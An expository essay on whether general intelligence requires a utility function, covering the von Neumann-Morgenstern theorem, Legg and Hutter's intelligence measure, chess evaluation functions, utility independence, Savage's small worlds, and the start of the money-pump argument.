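# Does general intelligence require a utility function?

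## The question and the terms it needs

A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to model how people choose between risky prospects, and philosophers use them to study what makes a set of preferences consistent. In artificial intelligence, a utility function can also be part of the program itself. An engineer who wants a program to win a game or allocate scarce computing time can define a score and have the program search for actions that raise it. These are tasks for narrow AI, systems that do one kind of thing. Researchers disagree about whether the idea extends to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle roughly the range of problems that people can.

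In a 2016 talk at Stanford University, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, argued that general intelligence does require a utility function. MIRI's transcript of the talk is titled *AI Alignment*. He predicted that sufficiently advanced agents will have lost most of their self-defeating habits and "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". His main reason was that an agent with conflicting preferences will accept trades that together leave it poorer. He thought people, by contrast, are wildly inconsistent and don't really have utility functions.

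The following March, chaosmage (2017), a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, disputed this in *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only*. The post broke Yudkowsky's argument into three steps: incoherent decisions are foolish; an AGI shouldn't behave foolishly, so its decisions have to be coherent; and making coherent decisions is the same as having a utility function. Chaosmage accepted the first and third steps but doubted that an AGI must never be foolish, which Yudkowsky had left implicit.

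The doubt rests on four observations. First, humans are the most intelligent organisms on the planet, yet they have no utility function and make very incoherent decisions (chaosmage thought simpler animals are more consistent). Second, human success seems to depend on people wasting their lives on fool's errands, a few of which benefit everyone. For example, before anyone could settle the islands of the Pacific, people had to paddle beyond the horizon in canoes, and most of them died. Third, a utility function defines a direction towards a goal, so an AI with one unchanging function has one unchanging goal, unlike any intelligent organism we know. Fourth, agents with different utility functions would be irrelevant to each other at best and enemies at worst, so they could never form institutions, which are often smarter than their members.

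chaosmage did not conclude that single-minded machines are harmless or impossible. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, might well be buildable and unstoppable. It would just be a narrow AI. Nor did the post rule out every use of utility functions in a general one. People can behave for a while as if they had one, when they play chess for instance, and chaosmage saw no reason why an AGI shouldn't do likewise.

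Oscar Cunningham gave good answers to some of this in the comments. He described a shopper who can buy ten pieces of fruit and whose utility is the square root of the number of oranges plus the square root of the number of apples. Ten oranges score about 3.2, while five of each score about 4.5, so the shopper buys a mix. A single utility function can therefore balance many wants, even if we call it "one goal". The complaint that the goal is "unchanging" is harder to answer, since this shopper's tastes never change. Cunningham also pointed out that agents with different utility functions can trade whenever both benefit, which removes most of the reason to worry that they would be enemies.

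The argument from human intelligence is stronger. If people are generally intelligent and have no utility function, then general intelligence does not strictly require one. But Yudkowsky had already granted that people have none, and his prediction was about agents more capable than people. His main disagreement with chaosmage is over whether inconsistency is a flaw that such agents would lose or part of what makes people intelligent. To settle that, we first need to be clear about what "having a utility function" means.

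### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preferring B to A as a judgment that B is more desirable or more worth choosing. Most philosophers also treat preference as a kind of judgment. Many economists instead identify it with choice, so that an agent prefers whatever it picks. The difference matters for machines because a program that selects between options has preferences by the economists' definition, but by the philosophers' definition someone would have to show that it judges one option to be better.

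If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, any three numbers that put the cities in that order record the ranking. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist whenever the agent can rank every pair without cycles. But numbers that record only an order can't be meaningfully averaged. Suppose one pair of outcomes has the numbers 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

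To get numbers that can bear averaging, one has to measure how far apart the outcomes lie, and Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, did this with lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. Offer the traveller a ticket that gives some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and adjust the chance until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The ticket's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok's. In general, for a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

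EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

This assumes that the traveller evaluates tickets by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for that to hold. A ≼ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A, A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)B} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

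- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. Of any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Preferences don't run in circles.
- **Continuity:** if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- **Independence:** A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}, for any C and any p above zero. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, then a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff beats a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

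An agent is coherent if its preferences meet all four axioms. None of them is trivial. Continuity, for example, implies that you would accept some sufficiently small chance of death in return for ten dollars. Many people deny this when asked, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. An agent that always puts safety first, and considers cost only to break ties, has orderly preferences that violate continuity. Commenting on chaosmage's post, username2 raised this kind of rule and asked why it should matter that no utility function fits it.

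The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function from the preferences. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good to the agent as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the lottery. Every lottery is therefore as good as a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best is the lottery's expected utility. A coherent agent prefers the gamble with the greater chance of the best outcome, so it prefers the lottery with the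 higher expected utility.

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1, then multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, which represent the same preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only options whose probabilities are given, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to estimate the chance of good weather herself. Leonard Savage (1954) proved a more general theorem in which the agent's preferences determine both its utilities and its probabilities. In the discussion under the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's version therefore has little bearing on real agents. Another replied that a few well-understood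 sources of chance are enough to work out an agent's other probabilities. For example, if you are indifferent between "A if it rains, otherwise B" and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, you are treating rain as 60% likely. This works if the agent keeps its beliefs and wants separate in some usable way, and the first commenter doubted that every agent does.

### Being representable and having a function inside

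The proof starts from an agent's preferences, whatever internal process produced them, and establishes that a mathematical function exists that fits them. In the comments under chaosmage's post, Cunningham first summarized the result by saying that an AGI "has to have a utility function", even if its builders created one by accident. Lumifer pointed out that the theorem applies only if the AGI sticks to the axioms, and that even then it shows only that a suitable function exists. The AGI need not know the function or be able to calculate it. Cunningham replied that this was what he had meant.

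An agent is *representable* if its choices match those of some expected-utility maximiser, whatever goes on inside it. It has an *explicit utility function* if one of its components is a utility function that it uses to produce those choices. By the theorem, being coherent is the same as being representable, so a coherent agent may or may not have an explicit utility function. The claim chaosmage conceded, that making coherent decisions is the same as having a utility function, is true if "having a utility function" means being representable, but false if it means having an explicit one.

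Another commenter, TheAncientGeek, complained that most arguments about utility functions conflate the two, and illustrated the difference with chess. A program that plays chess could be a general problem-solver whose utility function directs it to win at chess, which is how it looks from outside. It could equally be special-purpose code that has no reward signal or goal component to keep it on task, because it can do nothing else. The two programs could play the same moves over a game, but they would behave differently if something broke. An ordinary kettle that fails is still a kettle. TheAncientGeek imagined kettles made instead of an infinitely malleable substance that a separate gadget holds in shape. If the gadget fails, such a kettle might turn into a toaster or a spice rack.

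The inference also fails in the other direction, because an agent whose behaviour looks erratic may still contain an explicit utility function, such as one that rewards variety or makes the agent revise its lesser goals from time to time. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to an agent's internal structure. TheAncientGeek concluded from this that if an AI has no explicit utility function, nobody can make it safe by correcting its utility function. But representability may be all one needs to predict what an agent will do in familiar conditions.

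Yudkowsky's wording, "behave as if", commits him only to representability, and the more general theorems support nothing stronger. An agent can act as though it first worked out the probabilities and then chose the best option, without having separate parts for these steps. The commenter who had doubts about the casino version illustrated this with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

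A more modest defence of utility functions needs neither property. Gordon Seidoh Worley suggested in the same comments that they are a convenient simplification, because a method for controlling AI that fails on the simpler case of an agent with a utility function is very unlikely to work on messier ones. chaosmage found this sensible but noted that Yudkowsky was claiming more, since he was predicting how advanced agents will behave. The simplification can be useful even if that prediction is wrong.

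### Three things "bounded" can mean

The intuition that utility functions suit narrow tasks comes partly from the thought that these tasks are bounded. "Bounded" can describe the numbers a utility function assigns, the setting of the task or its goal.

A utility function is bounded in value if it has a highest and a lowest number. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky gave the example of a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. No outcome can be worth more than 1, but this function still gives the robot no reason to stop. The robot can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, so one more bucket always makes it slightly more probable, and a robot with enormous resources would keep pouring. Every utility function over a finite list of outcomes is bounded in value, however ambitious the agent.

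A *bounded domain* is a limited set of situations, actions and outcomes within which we assess a decision, such as one game of chess. This fits chaosmage's remark about people behaving as if they had utility functions within "well-defined areas of activity". The trouble with the cauldron robot came from having no such limits on what it could do. Yudkowsky observed that its crude function might not have caused much of a problem if the robot had only two options, one that left the cauldron full and one that left it empty.

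There are also goals that an agent can complete. In an example from denimalpaca, one of chaosmage's commenters, something like a utility function guides a baby from sitting to crawling to walking, and has no further use once the baby can walk. The cauldron example shows that a top score or a finite-sounding task isn't enough to make an agent stop, because an agent that maximises the probability of having finished always has a little more to do. To stop, it also needs something like a standard of "good enough" or another goal to move on to.

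### General intelligence as success at many goals

"General intelligence" also needs a definition, preferably one that doesn't settle the dispute in advance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then formalized this definition mathematically.

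In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent must guess how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a more capable agent will notice and change its guess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

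Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ, which represents the "ability to achieve goals". K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter measure as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

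Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weighting is the most contestable part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a ground for the formula. The exact weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and so can the ranking of two agents. Nobody can compute K, so in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg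 and Veness had to look for a practical test that approximates the measure.

The breadth of the measure matters more for the question of utility functions than its exact weights. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low. It excels at chess, but chess carries little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in every other environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, and mostly repeats the best of them, scores higher. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

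The rewards belong to the environments. Legg and Hutter decided against building a goal into the agent because that would limit each agent to one goal. They wanted agents that could be given a new goal each time, and they used a reward signal to convey the goal because an agent may not understand language. They describe the goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, like that of a dog that always wants treats but has to learn a different trick for each. In the forum discussion *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals*, one participant noted that each environment is in effect a task that already contains its goal.

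So the measure scores success at many goals and leaves open what the agent itself wants, if anything. But an agent that doesn't bother with the rewards will score badly, however able it is. Another participant in that discussion gave the example of a child who works through a set of reasoning puzzles without any particular interest in them, and we might still call that child bright. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

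The highest possible score on the measure goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Hutter that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments it might be in. AIXI is therefore an expected-utility maximiser with total reward as its utility. This doesn't settle the dispute in Yudkowsky's favour, because the score is itself expected reward, so the top scorer will be whatever maximises expected reward. AIXI is also uncomputable, so every agent that anyone could build ranks below it. The definition places no limits on how those agents work inside, and they may or may not contain a utility function. AIXI also bears on chaosmage's equation of one function with one goal, since its utility function never changes, yet it would play chess in one environment and guess coins in the next.

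### Three separate questions

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* objects that people argue for or against utility functions without stating which claim they mean, and it separates four: (1) the first AGI will behave as if it maximised a utility function; (2) AI well beyond the human level will do so more and more; (3) utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences; and (4) a person's values, given enough time and resources for reflection, would converge on some utility function. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first, on the grounds that the pressure towards consistency grows with ability and has not yet taken full effect at the human level.

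The dispute between Yudkowsky and chaosmage involves three separate questions. The first is whether a generally intelligent agent must have a utility function at all, either in the sense that one can represent its choices or in the stronger sense that an explicit one produces them. The second is whether, if the agent has one, a single fixed function could cover everything it does, in every domain and for as long as it exists. The third is whether an agent without one could still adopt a utility function just for the length of a task, as a person does when playing chess.

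## Chess and what makes a domain bounded

Chess is the usual example of a task that a utility function fits. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, thought it an ideal first problem for a thinking machine because it is "sharply defined", both in the moves it allows and in its goal, checkmate. The rules also guarantee that every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, and Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves. A game can end only in a win, a loss or a draw, so a utility function for a chess player needs only three values.

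Chess involves no luck, except in deciding who moves first, and both players see the whole board. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown from this that every position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. Let f(P) be the exact value of a position P: +1 if it is won, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if it is lost. A machine that could calculate f could play perfectly just by choosing the legal move that leads to the position with the highest value. For Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a simple rule about binary digits gives f, and engineers had already built a machine that played it without mistakes.

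Nobody knows of such a rule for chess. One could in principle work backwards from the end of every possible game, but there are too many games. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by about a thousand, and a game of 40 moves has around 10^120 variations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The payoffs of chess are simple, but in the middle of a game nobody can usually tell which one a move will lead to.

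### Payoffs and evaluation functions

Players get round this by judging positions. An *evaluation function* is an estimate of how well an unfinished position serves a goal, whereas the payoffs are the values of the final outcomes. Shannon illustrated the idea with a formula that compares the two sides. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it is

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

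K, Q, R, B and N are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights, and P on the right-hand side is the number of pawns. D, S and I count weak pawns (doubled, backward and isolated), and M is the number of legal moves. If White is a rook up but has two isolated pawns, and everything else is equal, White's score is 5 − 1 = 4. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough guesses. The king's weight of 200 represents checkmate in the formula, and any number larger than all the other terms combined would have worked.

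The machine applies the formula to positions a few moves ahead, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The worst replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The calculation should not stop in the middle of an exchange. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, White is nine points ahead only until Black recaptures.

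This explains why good players give up material. Suppose White can sacrifice a queen and force checkmate two moves later. Right after the sacrifice, the formula gives about −9, but the position is a certain win for White. Material matters only because it tends to lead to wins, and here White can see the win directly. Shannon expected his machine to play such combinations "brilliantly" if they fell entirely within the number of moves it could examine. If the checkmate lay one move beyond that limit, the machine would count the lost queen but not the checkmate, and would reject the sacrifice.

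Shannon's formula comes close to being the machine's utility function if that term means whatever numbers a program uses to make its choices. The program maximises nothing else, and winning enters only through the weight of 200 on the king. But the formula is a means to the payoffs and is judged by them. Shannon pointed out that changing the coefficients changes the machine's style, so two programs with the same goal could weigh a weak pawn quite differently. He also considered a higher-level program that would adjust the coefficients to get the largest share of wins. Adjusting the payoffs in the same way would make no sense, because they define what the adjustments are meant to achieve.

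An evaluation function, unlike a utility function, also doesn't have to rank gambles correctly when its scores are averaged. Shannon's formula gives a score of 9 for being a queen ahead. A coin flip between being two queens ahead and being one pawn ahead averages (18 + 1)/2 = 9.5. But Shannon remarks that a player with an extra queen may have an easy win, while a player with an extra pawn may have a very difficult one. A player who wants to win should therefore take the certain queen, even though the coin flip has the higher average.

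Modern programs deal with this by tying their scores to results. Stockfish is a free chess program much stronger than any human. According to its documentation, its scores used to represent pawns, so +1 meant an advantage of one pawn. The program now evaluates positions with a neural network that gives much less weight to material, and its developers have rescaled the scores so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.0 means that a draw is nearly certain and that a win and a loss are equally likely.

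These chances come from games in which Stockfish played itself, with a minute per player and 0.6 seconds added for each move. The published curves describe version 15.1, from December 2022. According to the Stockfish documentation, the chances depend on the opponent and the time limit, and even a negative score can turn into a win against a weak player. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes a very different conversion, in which a one-pawn advantage gives about 59% and a level position 50%. A level position has the same expected result under both conversions if a draw counts as half a win, but for a player who needs to win, a 50% chance of winning is far better than a nearly certain draw.

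In some endings the program can do without estimates, because databases called tablebases hold the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported 200.00 on entering a position that a tablebase lists as won, and 199.50 when it has found a forced way to reach one in 25 moves. In other positions it still has to estimate, and it skips most moves to save time. At great depth it searches an average of about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available each turn, so it misses some short checkmates that a slower, exhaustive search would find.

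### What a draw is worth

The rules of chess rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they don't set how much better each result is than the next. Shannon's values of +1, 0 and −1 put the draw halfway, as does the usual tournament scoring of 1, ½ and 0. The draw's exact value makes no difference to a perfect player, who knows which result each move leads to and only has to pick the best one. It matters to real players because they choose between lotteries, in which each move gives some chance of a win, a draw or a loss.

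Suppose a player can choose between a safe line of play, with a 10% chance of winning, an 85% chance of drawing and a 5% chance of losing, and a sharp line, with chances of 40%, 15% and 45%. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw d, the safe line is worth 0.10 + 0.85d and the sharp line 0.40 + 0.15d.

| The player's situation | Value of a draw | Safe line | Sharp line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
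| Only a win helps in the tournament | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A draw is enough | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ordinary scoring, the safe line is slightly better. If she cares only about first prize and needs a win to take it, the sharp line is four times as good. If a draw would secure the prize, the safe line is clearly better. The two lines are equally good when 0.10 + 0.85d = 0.40 + 0.15d, where d is the value of a draw as a fraction of a win. This gives d = 3/7, or about 0.43.

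The best move thus depends on facts outside the rules of chess, even when the board, the opponent and the probabilities are the same. The opponent's aims can change too. Shannon's method assumes that whatever is good for White is equally bad for Black. But if both players need a win, a draw is bad for both, and Black may turn down a draw that she would accept under that assumption.

We can still use a utility function for the game, because the player maximises expected utility in each row of the table. But she has to get the value of d from outside the game, and it may have changed by the next round.

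### Utility independence

Decision analysts have a condition for when someone can ignore what lies outside a domain. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced it in 1971, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made it a standard tool for decisions with several objectives. Let y be the outcome inside the domain, here the result of the game, and let z be everything outside it that the agent cares about or that affects what the outcome is worth, such as the tournament standings. Then y is *utility independent* of z if the agent's preferences between lotteries over y, with z held fixed, do not depend on the value of z.

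When this holds, the agent's overall utility function has the form

u(y, z) = a(z) + b(z)v(y), with b(z) > 0.

Here v(y) is the utility function for the domain alone, which consists of the three numbers for win, draw and loss. The term a(z) raises or lowers all three values by the same amount, as may happen if the player is ill this week and every result feels worse. The factor b(z) is the importance of the game, and may be larger in a final than in a friendly. It has to be positive, because a negative factor would reverse the preferences, as for a parent who would rather lose to a small child. A common simplifying assumption is that b is the same for every z, which makes utility the sum of one part for the domain and one for everything outside it.

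The formula follows because a utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. By assumption, the agent's preferences between lotteries over y are the same for every z, so a single function v represents them all. For each z, a(z) adjusts the zero and b(z) the unit.

This also shows why a player can ignore the outside when the condition holds. The expected utility of a line of play is a(z) + b(z) times the expected value of v. Because a(z) and b(z) are the same for every line and b(z) is positive, the line with the highest expected value of v also has the highest expected utility.

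The tournament breaks the condition. If the formula were right, then the position of the draw between a loss and a win,

[u(draw, z) − u(loss, z)] / [u(win, z) − u(loss, z)],

would be the same for every z, since a(z) cancels in the subtractions and b(z) in the division. In the three situations above it is 0.5, 0 and 1. No choice of a and b can repair that. The player never comes to prefer losing to winning, so in a loose sense her goal stays the same throughout, but her preferences between risky lines of play change completely.

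One remedy is to enlarge the domain and define the utility function over the whole tournament, with first prize worth 1 and anything else worth 0. Suppose a win today would secure the prize, a loss would rule it out, and a draw would be enough only if a rival fails to win on another board. If the rival fails to win with probability p, regardless of how her own game goes, a draw is worth p. She should play the safe line if p is above 3/7 and the sharp line if it is below.

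The remedy works, but it only moves the domain's boundary, and things outside the new boundary can still affect preferences inside it. The value of second prize may depend on whether the player has rent to pay, and a professional may care more about next year's invitations than about this year's cup. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* also considers using its formulas as approximations where the assumptions fail. An approximation is surely good enough for most games, since people playing for an hour seldom have to consider how much a draw matters to the rest of their lives.

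### Savage's small worlds

In the enlarged tournament, a draw was no longer a final outcome but a lottery that pays out if the rival fails. Leonard Savage, whose theorem covers agents that have to estimate their own probabilities, thought this was true of nearly everything we call an outcome. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, revised from his 1954 book) describes decisions in terms of acts, states of the world and consequences. In his first example, someone has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The acts are to break the sixth into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. The states are that the egg is good or rotten. Each combination of act and state gives a consequence, such as a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

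If the description leaves something out, Savage's first response is to add it. A cook who doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette needs four states instead of two. A cook who wonders what to do after a disaster needs more acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Steps like these turn a chain of decisions into a single choice of a plan that covers every contingency.

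Savage summed up this attitude in the proverb "Look before you leap", and set against it another, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought there was some truth in both. Taken to its extreme, the first would have you plan the rest of your life now, down to the smallest detail, which he called "utterly ridiculous". People cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they look before they leap within a *small world*, a simplified decision problem that leaves out most of what could matter. Savage could not give rules for choosing small worlds and suspected that it took judgment and experience.

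In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son takes the remark about chess to mean that the axioms yield optimal choices only in small worlds. That makes chess hard to classify. It contains far too many possibilities for anyone to plan for them all, though it looks like the perfect small world because its rules allow no surprises on the board. Shannon's evaluation function can be seen as a way of making chess smaller, since a program looks only a few moves ahead and then treats the score as if it were the result.

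Savage returned to the problem later in the book with the example of Jones, who has to choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Jones can treat these as three sure consequences only by ignoring other uncertainties. The convertible is worth much more if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and neither car is worth having if illness in the family is about to take all his money. Each consequence in the small world is therefore an act in the large one, with uncertain results of its own. This raises the question of when a small world gives the right answers about the large one.

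For Savage a satisfactory small world, which he called a microcosm, has to obey his axioms and also give the same probabilities as the large world. The second requirement can fail while the first is met. Suppose Jones thinks prices are equally likely to stay level or to double next year. He can have a ticket that pays a thousand dollars if they stay level, or one that pays the same if they double. He prefers the first, because the money will buy twice as much. If we treat "a thousand dollars" as a single consequence with a fixed utility, Jones seems to think level prices more likely. Say the money is worth 2 to him with level prices and 1 with doubled ones. The probability we would work out from his choices is

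(2 × ½) / (2 × ½ + 1 × ½) = 2/3,

although he believes it is ½. His preferences are perfectly consistent, so nothing in them warns us of the error. Savage's name for a small world that obeys the axioms but may have the wrong probabilities is a pseudo-microcosm. He found, with some surprise, that utilities don't suffer from the same problem: each small-world consequence can always keep its expected value in the large world as its utility.

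The error can't arise if the difference in value between any two consequences is the same whichever small-world event happens. Savage was confident that this condition holds for ordinary lotteries, since the number on a winning ticket doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner. In the tournament, it holds as long as the rival's game doesn't depend on our player's. It may fail if the rival watches our player's board and adjusts his risks to what he sees, because then the value of her draw depends on how she got it.

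Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled in practice. But he found no way to check the condition without taking the large world more seriously than he wanted to, and he called this "ground for caution". *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) reports that he later connected his discussion of small worlds with doubts about the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state of the world. Without that assumption, an agent's choices no longer determine a unique set of probabilities and utilities.

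### Is a large world just a harder one?

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore draws the much stronger conclusion that Savage's theory is valid only in small worlds, a view he had also defended in his book *Rational Decisions* (2009). He compares people who apply the theory everywhere to flat-earthers. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. This is true, as nearly as anyone can measure, of a triangle drawn in a field, but the angles of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to more.

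Binmore starts from the fact that the axioms require only consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts so well in its own area. On Savage's behalf, Binmore defends consistency as a way to test one's hunches. You imagine each piece of news that might arrive, ask what you would believe after hearing it, and revise your answers until they are consistent, and only after this revision are your probabilities worth acting on.

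This procedure requires a list of all the news that might arrive. A large world has no such list, and sooner or later something happens that the agent had never considered. Binmore gives the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example. After such an event, it may be quite reasonable to reverse an earlier judgment about which of two things is more likely, even though the standard rule for updating probabilities wouldn't produce the reversal. Binmore still considers the theory as good a modelling tool as any, and he doesn't object to its use in game theory, because a game is a small world "almost by definition".

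Binmore relies rather heavily on Savage, reporting that he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. In his book, Savage calls the task of planning a whole life in detail ridiculous, because no human being could do it. He adds that the "Look before you leap" principle is still the right one to study. These remarks fit just as well with the opposing view that a large world is the same kind of problem as a small one, only harder.

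Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, develops a version of that view. An ideal agent would reason from one model of everything. Real agents use simplified models that they know to be adequate only in some circumstances, and Laskey proposes to judge the search for such models by how well the results approximate the model of everything. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines the size of a world relative to the agent. It divides the complexity of the world, N, by a measure of the agent's cognitive ability, M, and calls the world small if N/M is small. As the ratio approaches zero, the agent almost always makes the same guess as an ideal reasoner. When the ratio is larger, the agent does best by ignoring some of the evidence and relying on rules of thumb. If this is right, a world that is large for us could be small for a sufficiently capable machine.

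Binmore argues that more computing power would not solve the problem, because large worlds exhaust whatever capacity we bring to them. Nobody blames Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. I think this is persuasive about Newton but leaves open what a much more capable agent could do. On the other side, *Learning in a Small/Big World* models a world that is too complicated for the agent, which is different from a world whose possibilities nobody has thought of. To remove surprises completely, an agent would need something like AIXI's starting point, a probability for every environment that a computer could simulate, and AIXI is uncomputable. So the opposing view is right about an ideal agent, but any agent that someone could build will have to work with an incomplete list of possibilities.

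Chess is a small world under some definitions and a large one under others. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. By that test, chess is a large world for every living player, even though its rules define every possibility. This kind of largeness is manageable in practice, since Stockfish plays superbly with an evaluation function and a selective search. Its success is much weaker evidence about problems in which the list of possibilities is incomplete, or in which a system can act outside the task.

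*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) proposes starting with a small model and enlarging it gradually, accepting that a new consideration may overturn an earlier choice. Savage's theory doesn't allow this, because he defined small worlds so that preferences inside them always agree with preferences in the large world, which assumes that the agent already has large-world preferences. The drawback of enlarging the model gradually is that an agent might commit to one bet when further thought would have recommended another, and the two bets together would guarantee a loss. *Defeasible Decisions* argues that this is harmless, because nobody who had committed to the first bet would then take the second.

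The tournament player needs both approaches. A complete plan of the kind Savage described would include switching to the safe line if she hears at move thirty that her rival has lost. But if the organisers announce a tie-break rule she had never imagined, her plan doesn't cover it, and she has to work out again what a draw is worth.

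## The argument that a competent agent must have a utility function

The tournament player changes what a draw is worth as her circumstances change. So far we have seen no reason why her values in one round should fit with her values in the next, or with anything else she wants. Yudkowsky thinks there is a reason, at least for agents more capable than people. The argument runs:

1. Competent agents avoid dominated strategies.
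2. An agent that is not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
3. So competent agents are representable.

A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that, whatever happens, turns out worse by the agent's own preferences than an available alternative. The second premise is usually supported with *money pumps*, which are series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it with less than it could have kept.

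In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with first suggesting this kind of argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky with developing it. Omohundro wanted to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from an agent's lack of exploitable weaknesses instead of from the axioms. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky described such weaknesses as ways of being "visibly stupid".

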